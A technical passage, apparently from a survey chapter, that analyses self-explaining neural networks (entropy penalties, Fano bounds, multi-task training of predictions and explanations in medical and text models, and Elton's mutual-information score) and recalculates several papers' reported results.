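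Computing the penalty requires P(y|θ), but the network outputs P(y|x,θ). Averaging over the attributes that occur with a given vector gives the missing quantity:

P(y|θ) = E[P(y|x′,θ)], with x′ drawn from P(X|θ)

For a batch of n cases, with m sampled sets of attributes x′ₖ for each case, the estimate is then

Ĥ = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_y P(y|xᵢ,φ(cᵢ)) log₂[(1/m) Σₖ P(y|x′ₖ,φ(cᵢ))]

The printed equations omit the minus sign throughout, so they give the negative of the entropy. Adding this quantity to a loss that training minimises has the intended effect, but maximising it, as the surrounding text would suggest, pushes the network towards one vector per class. (The paper's negative log-likelihood loss also lacks its minus sign.) The final version also omits the factor 1/m. For a fixed m this does not affect training, but with ten samples it would lower a reported entropy by 3.3 bits.

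The two versions of the paper also draw x′ from different distributions, and neither is exactly the one the definition requires. The earlier version draws x′ from the attributes of every case in the batch, which overstates H(Y|θ) when attributes and vectors are correlated, as they would be if urban households had both different survey answers and a different vector. The final version draws x′ from P(X|c), the distribution of attributes given the case's own context. This gives H(Y|C), which is at most H(Y|θ) because several contexts can share a vector.

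The difference is largest when the attributes come from the context, as when they are a shrunken copy of the same image. The only possible x′ is then the case's own, so the estimate becomes the uncertainty of the prediction, and the penalty only makes the network less confident. Yet Al-Shedivat and colleagues give this situation as an example of where the penalty can help. They suggest either learning P(X|C) or making small random changes to xᵢ. The random changes avoid the problem, but the result then depends on how large they are.

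They call the estimate unbiased, but it isn't, because it takes the logarithm of an average. When the average over sampled attributes is too low, the logarithm changes more than when the average is too high by the same amount. The errors therefore don't cancel, and with independent samples Ĥ is too high on average.

Suppose that under some vector the network gives a probability of 0.9 for half the cases and 0.1 for the other half. The true H(Y|θ) is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. The estimate averages 1.74 bits with one independent sample and 1.37 with two. The earlier version's batch average includes the case's own attributes, which biases the estimate downward instead, to an average of 0.73 bits for a batch of two. The bias shrinks as the number of samples grows, but an estimate from a small batch is unsafe to report as a measurement.

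### What the experiments found

Al-Shedivat and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty on MNIST and on the film reviews. The validation error hardly changed until the penalty's coefficient was about ten times the size of the prediction loss, and networks with a stronger penalty relied more on their attributes. They measured this reliance as the share of the error from context alone that the attributes remove:

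(error from c − error from x and c) / error from c

Even without the penalty, their lower bound on this share was 10–20% for the digits and 40–60% for the film reviews, and they concluded that the network learns meaningful explanations anyway.

That conclusion is much better supported for the reviews than for the digits. In the final version, the film-review error is 6.24% when the attributes are topics. If the true share is near the lower bound, the context alone would give an error of roughly 10–16%, so the attributes would prevent many mistakes. On MNIST, where the full model's error is about 0.75%, the same calculation gives 0.8–0.9% from context alone. The attributes would then correct only one or two digits in a thousand, and the weights a person inspects would almost never affect the answer.

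### What Fano's inequality guarantees

Al-Shedivat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the attributes' contribution to accuracy, which they state as Proposition 4. It rests on Fano's inequality, a standard result that turns uncertainty into a minimum error rate. Let Pₑ be the probability of error when guessing the label from θ alone, and |Y| the number of classes. Then

h(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(|Y| − 1) ≥ H(Y|θ)

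Here h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The left side is the most uncertainty that can remain after a guess with this error rate. It includes uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong and, if so, which other class is right.

Since h(Pₑ) is at most 1 bit and log₂(|Y| − 1) is less than log₂|Y|, it follows that Pₑ ≥ (H(Y|θ) − 1)/log₂|Y|. Now suppose that H(Y|θ) is at least δ and that the full network is right with probability at least 1 − ε. Guessing from θ alone is right with probability 1 − Pₑ, so the difference between the two is

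contribution of the attributes ≥ (δ − 1)/log₂|Y| − ε

This bound guarantees nothing for two classes. H(Y|θ) can't exceed 1 bit, so δ − 1 is at most zero and the bound is at most −ε. The poverty and film-review experiments both have two classes. With ten classes, δ can reach log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which gives a bound of at most 2.32/3.32 − ε, or about 0.70 − ε. This is still loose, because a vector that reveals nothing about ten equally common classes allows a correct guess 10% of the time, so the true contribution would be at least 0.90 − ε.

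The proof gives no guarantee for two classes only because it replaces h(Pₑ) with 1. With two classes, log₂(|Y| − 1) is zero, so the original inequality becomes h(Pₑ) ≥ H(Y|θ). If δ is 0.72 bits, Pₑ must be at least 0.20, because h(0.20) = 0.72. In a network with 5% error, the attributes would contribute at least 15 percentage points of accuracy. This form of the inequality is the better one for two-class models.

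### The poverty example recalculated

The same conversion changes how the poverty result looks. Al-Shedivat and colleagues estimate the label's conditional entropy at about 77% when the encoder picks one weight vector and about 72% when it picks the other. They say these high entropies, together with the network's high accuracy, make them confident in the explanations.

The paper doesn't convert the entropies into error rates. The calculation here assumes that the percentages are fractions of a bit, which is the natural reading because the entropy of two classes can't exceed 0.69 nats, and 0.77 and 0.72 are both above that. It also assumes that each cluster of households gets exactly one of the two vectors, although the encoder can mix them, and that the entropies describe the same population as the test set.

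If a yes-or-no label has an entropy of 0.77 bits among clusters with the same vector, the more common label makes up about 77.5% of them. At 0.72 bits, it makes up about 80%. Someone who knew only which vector the encoder had picked could therefore guess the label correctly about 77–80% of the time. The full network was right 81.5% of the time, so applying the weights to the survey answers gained between 1.4 and 4 percentage points, or two to six of the 142 test clusters, which is within sampling error.

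The survey answers may still matter. Ignoring sampling error, an accuracy of 81.5% leaves at most h(0.185) = 0.69 bits of uncertainty, so the answers must supply at least 0.03 to 0.08 bits beyond the vector, depending on how often the encoder picks each one. Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in probability that leave the verdict the same. But the entropies are much weaker evidence than the "77%" figure makes them seem.

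The entropies also don't show why the label can be guessed so well from the vectors. The vectors might track how wealthy an area is. Or one label might be much more common than the other, in which case always guessing it would do about as well, and the vectors might reveal nothing. Telling these apart requires H(Y), the entropy of the label before the vector is known. Logistic regression on the same image features reached only 62.5%. If the vectors do reveal this much about the label, either the encoder must have extracted a good deal more from the images, or the entropies must describe data the network had trained on.

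A builder can avoid the conversion by measuring the contribution directly, for example by shuffling the attributes among test cases that received the same vector and seeing how far accuracy falls. This is easy with a two-entry dictionary because each vector occurs many times.

### When the context should matter

A context can be informative for good reasons. Suppose satellite images identify urban areas and 95% of urban clusters really aren't poor. The urban vector then leaves only 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the label. If the survey answers identify the remaining 5% perfectly, they supply all 0.29 bits. The weights are then as useful as they can be, yet high accuracy combined with low entropy would mark them as spurious. At full strength, the penalty would also require the vector to be independent of the label, so the network could no longer use the fact that urban areas are richer.

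This objection is sound, and it limits what H(Y|θ) should be used for. The ratio I(Y;X|θ)/H(Y|θ), the share of the remaining uncertainty that the attributes resolve, is a fairer test of the weights. It would be 1 in the urban example and 0 for a network that ignores its attributes. Another option is to give the context its own visible term:

log-odds = b(c) + θ(c)·x

The builder can then penalise what θ reveals while leaving b(c) unpenalised, and show both to the reader. A doctor or official would see that the area accounts for most of a prediction and the survey answers for the rest. They still would not see how the network computes b(c), but the display would no longer attribute the context's influence to the attributes.

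The penalty harms prediction least when the attributes come from the context, because the attributes may then hold everything the prediction needs. The published tests, on digits and film reviews, used such attributes, so they reveal little about how much the penalty would harm prediction when the context holds information that the attributes lack.

### When weights and concepts come from the same input

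All of these tests assume that the encoder has no access to the attributes its weights will multiply. In SENN, the weights and the concept scores both come from the same input, so a meaningless explanation can get a perfect score.

Suppose a network reads a scan, and its only concept is which lung the nodule is in, coded +1 for left and −1 for right. In this invented population, the side has nothing to do with cancer. The weight generator can see both the side and the signs of malignancy, and it emits whichever weight produces the right answer:

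| Nodule | Side | Weight | Weight × side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, left | +1 | +1 | +1 (malignant) |
| Malignant, right | −1 | −1 | +1 (malignant) |
| Benign, left | +1 | −1 | −1 (benign) |
| Benign, right | −1 | +1 | −1 (benign) |

If the four cases are equally common, each weight occurs equally often with malignant and benign nodules, so H(Y|θ) is 1 bit. Once the weight is known, the side determines the answer, so I(Y;X|θ) is also 1 bit. The entropy penalty therefore has nothing to correct, and shuffling the sides among nodules with the same weight would reduce accuracy to chance, as it would if the side mattered. This is the empty solution θ(x) = f(x)x/‖x‖² with a single input of ±1.

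The test can also fail a good explanation. If the generated weights differ even slightly from one input to the next, say 2.00 for one scan and 2.01 for another, each vector identifies its scan. Knowing θ then means knowing the input, so I(Y;X|θ) is zero even if the weights match the gradient exactly. Rounding the weights to the precision a reader would notice reduces this problem, but makes the result depend on the rounding.

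The network's designer can restore the separation by withholding the concepts from the weight generator, though this is hard when the concepts and weights come from the same image. Alternatively, the designer can change the concept in the input and let the network generate new weights. Going by the displayed weight of +1, mirroring a scan of a malignant nodule in the left lung should change the output to benign. But the network would generate a weight of −1 for the mirrored scan and still output malignant.

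Most of the contextual network's own experiments need this kind of test as well, because their contexts and attributes overlapped. In a second hospital dataset, covering 4,000 intensive-care patients, the context was 48 hours of measurements and the attributes were the last recorded value of each. Only the Ugandan data had separate sources for contexts and attributes.

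## Training prediction and explanation as two tasks

Many self-explaining models learn from examples labeled with both the right answer and the right explanation, and a single network outputs both. This multi-task training works for any explanation that people can supply as a label. It rewards the network for giving the right explanation but doesn't require it to use that explanation to reach its answer, whereas a model that generates its own weights has to apply them.

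### One trunk and two losses

When the prediction and explanation branches share a trunk, training minimises

L = L_Y + λL_E

where L_Y is the error in the prediction, L_E is the error in the explanation compared with its label, and λ sets how much the explanation counts.

The weights in each branch affect only one of the two errors, so training adjusts them to reduce only that error. The trunk's weights affect both, so each training step moves them against the combined gradient, ∇L_Y + λ∇L_E. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the explanation labels work like extra training data for the prediction. A larger λ makes the step favor the explanation task more when the gradients conflict.

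Joint training does not force the two branches to use the same features. Suppose that malignancy depends only on a nodule's size, x₁, and the spiculation label only on its spikes, x₂. The trunk can pass both measurements to the branches unchanged, as two latent units z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂. If the prediction branch uses only z₁ and the explanation branch only z₂, both can have zero error, whatever λ is. If large nodules tend to be spiky, the two outputs will usually agree, and the explanation will seem plausible to a radiologist even though it played no part in the prediction.

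The gradients don't correct this. Write the trunk as a matrix W, the prediction as ŷ = a·Wx and the explanation as ê = b·Wx, where a and b are the branch weights. If each loss is half the squared error, the trunk's gradient is

(ŷ − y)axᵀ + λ(ê − e)bxᵀ

where y and e are the labels. A training step of size η on the explanation part changes the prediction for the same input by

Δŷ = −ηλ(ê − e)(a·b)‖x‖²

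In the example, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), so a·b = 0. An error in the explanation changes the shared trunk but does not change the prediction, however large λ is.

Counting the units that both branches use wouldn't reveal the separation either. If the trunk computes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, the prediction branch can recover size as (z₁ + z₂)/2, and the explanation branch can recover spikes as (z₁ − z₂)/2. Both branches then use both units, but the prediction still depends only on size and the explanation only on spikes.

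A narrow enough trunk forces the branches to share features, but makes their outputs less accurate. With a single unit, both outputs are multiples of the same number. If size and spikes have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, and λ is 1, the best single unit is their sum, and each output captures 80% of the variance in its label instead of all of it. If size and spikes were uncorrelated, the unit would carry only size when λ is below 1 and only spikes when λ is above 1. Trunks in practice have far more units, so the branches can usually rely on different ones. *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (2021) also warns that learning the tasks in parallel may decouple decisions from explanations, and its design computes the decision from the concepts.

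### Teaching explanations as labels

*TED* (Teaching Explanations for Decisions; Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019) likens its approach to how a supervisor trains a new loan officer. The supervisor shows the officer past applications, says whether to approve or reject each one, and gives a reason such as "insufficient salary". TED requires training data in the same form, with an input X, a label Y and an explanation E for every example. The explanation doesn't have to mention the inputs.

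The simplest version merges each label and explanation into one combined class, such as "reject, insufficient salary", trains any ordinary classifier on these classes, and splits each prediction back into a label and an explanation. Hind and colleagues tested this on noughts and crosses. They labelled all 4,520 unfinished positions with a preferred move and one of four reasons (win, block, threaten, or take an empty square), which gives 36 combined classes. A small neural network chose the right move 96.5% of the time when trained on moves alone and 97.4% when trained on moves and reasons. The network trained on both gave the right explanation in 96.3% of positions. The test set was a tenth of the positions, so the gain in move accuracy amounts to about four positions.

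Their other test used about 10,000 applications for home-equity loans. The data had no explanations, so they took two rules that predicted repayment with 72% accuracy, changed every label that disagreed with the rules, and derived eight explanations from the rules' conditions. A random forest (a large collection of decision trees) trained with these explanations predicted the altered labels with 99.6% accuracy and the explanations with 99.4%. Without explanations in the training data, its accuracy on the labels was 99.2%. They acknowledge that this way of creating the data may have inflated the figures.

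Combining the classes guarantees that the two outputs are consistent. If no training example pairs "approve" with "insufficient salary", the classifier can't output that pair. But it could still reject an applicant because of their postcode and report "insufficient salary", if postcode predicts salary well enough. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that TED is meant to replicate a human user's reasoning rather than probe the model's.

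A follow-up by Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, raised the number of explanations to more than 30. Random forests stayed near 100% accuracy on both labels and explanations, but LightGBM, another tree-based method, became unstable, and its label accuracy was sometimes 40% lower than without explanations. Accuracy fell only slightly when just 10% of the training examples came with explanations and a model filled in the rest. Rules generated all of these explanations, which makes them easier to learn than a person's reasons would be. The paper leaves open what a system should do when its predicted label and explanation contradict each other, which may happen if someone adds explanations to existing labels.

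### Skin lesions and smells

Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, tried the version with a shared trunk and two branches. Their main dataset had 2,000 training images and 600 test images of skin lesions in three classes: melanoma, seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth) and ordinary moles. A person without medical expertise had sorted the images into 47 groups of similar appearance, each within a single class. The class was the label, and the group served as the explanation. They fine-tuned AlexNet, an early image network, with nine values of λ:

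| Training | λ | Label accuracy | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | – | 70.45% | – |
| Explanations only | – | 66.28% | 41.07% |
| Both | 0.01 | 67.11% | 28.38% |
| Both | 0.1 | 66.44% | 28.38% |
| Both | 1 | 65.44% | 44.74% |
| Both | 10 | 67.78% | 42.74% |
| Both | 25 | 71.45% | 43.24% |
| Both | 50 | 66.94% | 40.57% |
| Both | 100 | 67.61% | 41.40% |
| Both | 250 | 67.11% | 39.57% |
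| Both | 500 | 63.27% | 39.07% |

Codella and colleagues conclude that multi-task training improved both outputs and that this shows the value of sharing information. The table doesn't support this conclusion for the labels. Joint training beat the label baseline at one setting out of nine, by one percentage point (six images), and the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.9 points. Because both networks classified the same images, the significance of the difference depends on how many images only one of them got right. A lead of six would be significant only if there were fewer than ten such images, which is unlikely because each network misclassified more than 170.

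At λ = 0.01, the explanation has little effect on training, so the network should perform much like the one trained on labels alone, yet it got 20 more images wrong. Differences between training runs may therefore be larger than the claimed gain. Ordinary moles also make up 67% of the whole collection. If the test set has the same mix, a program that always answered "mole" would do about as well as most of the jointly trained networks.

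The evidence that labels help the explanations is a little stronger. Explanation accuracy was above its baseline at four settings, including all three from 1 to 25. The largest lead was 22 images, which is still only about 1.3 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. Some benefit is plausible because knowing the class rules out most of the groups.

Codella and colleagues improved the labels more convincingly with a different method. They trained a network to place images from the same group close together, then classified each new image by its nearest neighbours. All six versions labelled more images correctly than the label baseline, by 11 to 17 images, but their explanation accuracy was only about 34%.

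They also tested joint training on 476 molecules, each with average ratings from 49 people who had smelled it. The label was how pleasant the molecule smelled, in three bands, and the explanation was 19 other ratings, such as "sour" or "musky". Joint training put 31 of the 69 test molecules in the right band, compared with 34 and 36 for two methods trained on pleasantness alone. The best nearest-neighbour method got 45. On the original 0–100 scale, though, the plain linear model had the smallest error of any method, at 8.6 points, compared with 10.5 for that nearest-neighbour method.

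In all these experiments, explanation accuracy means agreement with whoever supplied the labels. A skin-lesion network scores well if it sorts images the way one non-expert did. Its explanation branch could do that by shape while its prediction branch detected melanoma by colour, and the reported accuracies would be the same. The two branches could also contradict each other, with one calling an image a mole and the other assigning it to a melanoma group. The original TED prevents this by combining each prediction and explanation into a single class.

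### Three networks for lung nodules

The lung-nodule networks use the same kind of training but connect the attributes to the diagnosis. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Segmentation, Attributes and Malignancy Prediction*, built a network that outlines the nodule, rates eight attributes and predicts malignancy from the features it uses to rate the attributes. On 1,404 nodules, its accuracy on malignancy was 97.58%, compared with 94.87% for a version trained on classification alone. Both figures count a rating as correct if it is within one point of the radiologists' average on a five-point scale. The paper's text gives the gain as 4.69%, but the figures in its table differ by 2.71 points.

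The full network also learned to outline the nodule, so this comparison can't show that the attributes helped. The gain is about 1.6 standard errors, based on the paper's reported errors. Combining two contrast settings when preparing the scans, instead of using one, raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.6 points with nothing else changed.

Shen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They trained their network on malignancy and five attributes, with a separate λ for each attribute, and compared it with the same network without the attribute branches. Besides the small rise in accuracy, the network with the branches detected 70.5% of malignant nodules, up from 66.8%, with no increase in false alarms. AUC rose in all four test folds, by 0.009 on average. The improvement looks real, but it may come from the extra layers in the branches rather than from the attribute labels. Training the network with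 the branches but with every λ set to zero would test this.

The attribute scores themselves were uneven. The table compares them with always guessing the commoner label, using the label counts for the whole dataset:

| Attribute | Accuracy | Always guessing the commoner label | AUC (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 90.8% | 88.3% | 0.930 |
| Texture | 83.4% | 87.8% | 0.850 |
| Margin | 72.5% | 61.4% | 0.776 |
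| Subtlety | 71.9% | 63.1% | 0.803 |
| Sphericity | 55.2% | 54.2% | 0.568 |

Training gave extra weight to the rarer label, which lowers accuracy on attributes like texture, where one label is much more common, so AUC is the fairer measure. The sphericity score is close to useless by either measure, and a radiologist would see it beside the other scores with no warning that it is unreliable. Shen and colleagues left out spiculation and lobulation, two of the attributes most closely tied to cancer, because the dataset had known labelling errors for them.

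The malignancy layer takes input from the inner layers of each attribute branch, so errors in predicting malignancy also train those layers. A layer in the "margin" branch can therefore learn signs of cancer unrelated to the margin.

LaLonde and colleagues removed the direct route from trunk to diagnosis. Their network, X-Caps, represents each of six attributes as a vector, called a capsule. The radiologist sees only each capsule's length, which serves as the attribute's score, but the malignancy layer applies its own weights to all 96 numbers in the capsules. This design gives the exact contribution of each capsule to the diagnosis, which LaLonde and colleagues describe as the exact contribution of each attribute, but it doesn't give the contribution of the score the radiologist sees.

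Suppose each capsule had only two numbers, and the spiculation capsule was (0.8, 0) for one nodule and (0, 0.8) for another. Both have length 0.8, so the radiologist sees the same spiculation score. If the diagnosis layer's weights for this capsule are 3 and −3, the capsule adds 2.4 to one nodule's malignancy score and subtracts 2.4 from the other's. Elton's complaint that nobody had shown the attribute scores to be related to the diagnosis therefore still applies to the displayed scores, even though the capsules are the diagnosis layer's only input. Computing the diagnosis from the six lengths alone would make it depend only on the displayed scores, but might reduce accuracy.

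X-Caps reached 86.39% accuracy on malignancy, against 77.04% for an ordinary capsule network. LaLonde and colleagues didn't test X-Caps without attribute training, so the effect of that training is unknown. They did undo three other changes one at a time, and accuracy fell to between 80.30% and 83.09%. They also report that X-Caps was more accurate than Shen and colleagues' network on every attribute the two share, for example by 85.4% to 55.2% on sphericity. But a rating from X-Caps counted as correct if it was within one point on the five-point scale, while the other network's answer counted only if it was the right one of two labels.

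### Predicting again from the explanation

Another approach trains prediction and explanation jointly, then discards the prediction. Zhang, Rudra and Anand (2021), in *Explain and Predict, and then Predict Again*, train a shared text encoder with one branch that predicts the answer and another that marks the words supporting it. The explanation labels are passages marked by people, and the loss is again L_Y + λL_E. A separate network then receives the text, with a full stop replacing each word the second branch did not mark, and makes the prediction the user gets.

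They tested the system, ExPred, on film reviews, on checking claims against Wikipedia-style passages, and on questions about a text. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and here averages the results for the two answers:

| Source of the prediction | Film reviews | Fact-checking | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network given the full text | 0.894 | 0.916 | 0.708 |
| ExPred, discarded joint prediction | 0.884 | 0.907 | 0.718 |
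| ExPred, final prediction | 0.915 | 0.894 | 0.698 |
| Final prediction, first stage trained on explanations only | 0.814 | 0.795 | 0.725 |
| Network given only human-marked words | 0.899 | 0.921 | 0.759 |

Restricting the final network to the marked words lowers the score by one or two points on two tasks and raises it by two on the other. The loss is small, and the link between explanation and prediction is much stronger because the final network doesn't receive the unmarked words. Those words can still influence which words the first stage marks, and since that stage has learned to predict the answer, its choice of words may itself reveal the answer.

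When the first stage also learned to predict the answer, the overlap between its marked words and the human ones rose from 0.142 to 0.348 on film reviews, and by less on the other tasks. The results were fairly stable for λ between 1 and 50, but predictions got rapidly worse above that. The best value was 2 for fact-checking, 5 for film reviews and 20 for reading questions, so a builder has to tune λ for each task.

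### Training a network alongside a simpler one

Explanation labels are expensive, and Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos, in *Exploring Multi-Task Learning for Explainability*, avoid them. They train a neural network, f, together with a linear model, g, whose weights serve as the explanation. The two share no layers. The loss links them through their outputs:

α × (prediction error of f) + (1 − α) × (g(x) − f(x))²

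Researchers usually train the network first and then fit the linear model to it. Joint training also adjusts the network to bring it closer to the linear model. Across five datasets, this made the linear model match the network much more closely in nearly every case. On census data, the share of variation in the network's output that the linear model captured rose from 57% to as much as 97%, while the network's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 83.6%.

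A short calculation shows where the improvement comes from. For house prices, the prediction loss was close to half the squared error when errors are small. If the network is flexible enough to fit anything, its best output is then a weighted average of the most accurate prediction and the linear model's prediction, with weight w = α/(2 − α) on the former. The best linear model stays the same, and the mean squared gap between the two models shrinks to w² times its original size. The measured gaps on California house prices follow this closely:

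| α | Network's error | Gap, measured | Gap, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 0.237 | 0.199 | – |
| 0.9 | 0.204 | 0.152 | 0.133 |
| 0.7 | 0.262 | 0.056 | 0.058 |
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| 0.3 | 0.381 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.403 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |

The explanation improves because the network itself becomes more linear. At α = 0.1, the network's error is 0.403, close to a plain linear model's 0.410, so a builder might as well use the linear model, which needs no separate explanation. Higher values of α are more useful. At α = 0.9, the network is more accurate than the one trained separately, and the gap is still about a quarter smaller.

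### Recent comparisons and transfer between models

Few studies test whether multi-task training gives better explanations than the alternatives. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (2022) found almost no work comparing ways of learning from explanations. *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model* (2025) reports that multi-task training improved a small language model's explanations more than training on counterfactual examples did. In *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues found that removing up to about 90% of the connections in multi-task vision networks did little harm to faithfulness. However, they computed the explanations post hoc and had no single-task networks for comparison.

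*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima et al., 2025) reports the most informative recent experiments. The model is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches, 49 in this case. It outputs a class and a score for how much each patch contributes to that class. The explanation labels come from SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates each patch's contribution by hiding many different sets of patches from a trained classifier. Unlike TED's labels, which describe how people reason, these labels describe how a classifier behaves.

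Producing such labels is slow, so Yoshikawa and colleagues designed a method that needs them for training on only one collection of images, for which they used the large ImageNet collection. They trained one network there with explanations and one without, and subtracted the second network's weights from the first's. They then added the difference, scaled by 0.7, to networks already trained to classify other kinds of images:

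θ_new = θ_target + 0.7(θ_with explanations − θ_without)

The method, task arithmetic, treats an ability as a direction in the space of a network's weights. Across ten datasets, average accuracy fell only slightly, from 89.0% to 88.6%, while the overlap between the network's ten highest-scoring patches and SHAP's rose from 0.076 to 0.279. The number of matching patches rose from between one and two to between four and five, compared with about two for random choice. Training directly on explanations for each dataset gave an overlap of 0.328.

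They also tested faithfulness, which agreement with SHAP's labels can't establish, by hiding patches in order of their scores and measuring how the network's confidence in its prediction changed. Over ten datasets and four measures, the network's own scores did at least as well as SHAP applied to the same network in 36 of 40 comparisons, and they beat random scores in all 40. These experiments give the most direct evidence in this section that a network trained on two tasks can produce faithful explanations.

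As a control, Yoshikawa and colleagues repeated the ImageNet training with the explanations shuffled, so that each image had another image's patch scores. The resulting weight difference still produced 96% of the improvement in agreement between the network's patch rankings and SHAP's, but only 57% of the improvement in picking the top patch. Most of the gain in ranking therefore came from general patterns in the patch scores that didn't depend on matching explanations to images. Adding a random weight change of the same size produced almost no improvement.

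Their analysis of the network's attention heads, which pass information between patches, found that classification and explanation share most of their computation and diverge only in the final layers. Joint training can therefore produce shared computation even when the loss doesn't require it. But using the same heads doesn't prove that both outputs rely on the same features. In the small linear network, for example, both branches could use both units while one measured size and the other measured spikes.

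## Scoring whether prediction and explanation draw on the same internal features

A network trained to both predict and explain may still compute its prediction and its explanation from different features. Elton proposed a score to detect this after objecting that neither lung-nodule team had shown that its attribute scores were related to the diagnosis.

### Which nodule networks the objection fits

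Elton describes the diagnosis and attribute branches as joined only near the base of the network. This fits only one of the two networks in *Encoding High-Level Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses* (LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci, 2019), the September 2019 version of the X-Caps paper. That network, DX-Caps, passes the scan through six shared layers and then splits into separate paths for malignancy and the attributes. In the other network, X-Caps, the malignancy layer takes input only from the attribute capsules, so the diagnosis is related to them by construction, although the radiologist sees only a score from each capsule.

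DX-Caps, the network with the looser connection, classified malignancy correctly for 80.17% of nodules, compared with 69.41% for X-Caps and 78.32% for an ordinary capsule network. LaLonde and colleagues concluded that X-Caps was too restrictive and that deep features discriminate better than interpretable ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the looser connection, because DX-Caps was also deeper and was trained to reproduce the spread of the radiologists' ratings instead of their average. The June 2020 version of X-Caps kept the restriction and was more accurate than all three.

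Guaranteeing a connection between the prediction and the explanation didn't make the explanation accurate, either. The 2019 X-Caps rated spiculation correctly for only 37.8% of nodules, even when ratings that were off by one point counted as correct.

The objection is stronger for Shen and colleagues' network, whose malignancy layer also takes features directly from the trunk. The version without attribute branches came within 0.009 of the full network's AUC, so the trunk features are nearly sufficient for the diagnosis. The full network could be using the attribute branches heavily or hardly at all.

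### How to compute the score

Elton starts from the layer where the two branches part. Its N units, L₁ to L_N, are the last numbers that both branches receive. The builder runs the network on a set of scans and records every unit's value, the diagnosis D and the attribute score Aⱼ for each scan. From these records the builder estimates the mutual information (MI) of each unit with the diagnosis and with the attribute. The score multiplies the two estimates for each unit and adds up the products:

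R(Aⱼ) = Σᵢ MI(Lᵢ, D) × MI(Lᵢ, Aⱼ)

A unit adds to the score only if it shares information with both outputs. Here is an invented layer with three units, in bits:

| | MI with diagnosis | MI with spiculation | MI with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Spiculation scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.23, and margin scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Each attribute column adds up to 0.9 bits, but margin scores lower because most of the information it shares with the units is in unit 3, which shares none with the diagnosis.

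Real layers are far larger. In Shen and colleagues' network, the layer where the branches split has between 32,000 and about 70,000 units, depending on how the convolutions handle the edges of the scan. The score would add up tens of thousands of products, each with its own estimation error.

The sign error in Elton's printed identity for mutual information does not change R, because it makes both factors in each product negative and the signs cancel.

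### Linfoot's coefficient

Elton also mentions a way to turn mutual information into a number between 0 and 1, which the mathematician E. H. Linfoot proposed in 1957:

r = √(1 − e^(−2 MI))

Mutual information must be in nats for this form. If it is in bits, 2 replaces e, as in *On Maximal Correlation, Mutual Information and Data Privacy* (2015). The sign error does matter here, because a negative MI would put a negative number under the square root.

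The formula comes from the Gaussian case. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Information correlation coefficient*, two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ have mutual information −½ ln(1 − ρ²). Substituting this gives e^(−2 MI) = 1 − ρ², so r = |ρ|. Elton writes that the coefficient reduces to the ordinary correlation, but the absolute value drops the sign. As a result, r would be the same whether spikes went with higher or lower malignancy scores, and so would R.

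Linfoot's coefficient never reaches 1 for yes-or-no outputs. Two fair bits that always agree share 1 bit, which gives √(1 − 2⁻²) = 0.866. In *Measuring Dependence via Mutual Information*, Lu (2011) gives an example where X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and Y is X². The coefficient is only 0.8485, even though X completely determines Y. Lu corrects this by dividing the exponent by 1 − MI/min{H(X), H(Y)}. As the shared information approaches its maximum, the exponent goes to minus infinity and the coefficient approaches 1. For the earlier table of 200 nodules, where the outputs share 0.32 bits, Linfoot's coefficient is 0.60, Lu's is 0.69 and the ordinary correlation is 0.64.

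The coefficient is also hard to estimate from small samples. Shevlyakov and Vasilevskiy (2017) found in *A Modification of Linfoot’s Informational Correlation Coefficient* that the average estimate could be off by more than 0.5 in simulations with Gaussian data. R uses plain mutual information instead, so it lacks even an imperfect 0-to-1 scale.

### Small networks that R misjudges

R can be computed exactly for networks with two latent units. In the first five networks below, each unit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The last network has continuous units.

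| Network | Do the branches use a common unit? | Information the outputs share, bits | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = L₁, A = L₂, units independent | No | 0 | 0 |
| D = L₁, A = L₂, units agree 90% of the time | No | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| D = L₁, A = L₂, units always agree | No | 1 | 2 |
| D = A = L₁, L₂ independent and unused | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| D = A = L₁ XOR L₂, units independent | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| D = size, A = spikes, each unit a mixture of both | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |

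R is correct when the units are separate and independent. L₁ shares 1 bit with the diagnosis and none with the attribute, while L₂ shares 1 bit with the attribute and none with the diagnosis, so the product is zero for each unit.

If the second unit duplicates the first, all four mutual informations become 1 bit and R is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, even though neither branch uses the other's unit. Overwriting L₂ would change the explanation but not the diagnosis. If instead L₁ detects large nodules, L₂ detects spiky ones, and the two agree for 90% of the nodules in the data, R is still 1.06. A network whose diagnosis and explanation both come from a single unit scores 1.00, so R ranks the network with separate features above the one with a shared feature.

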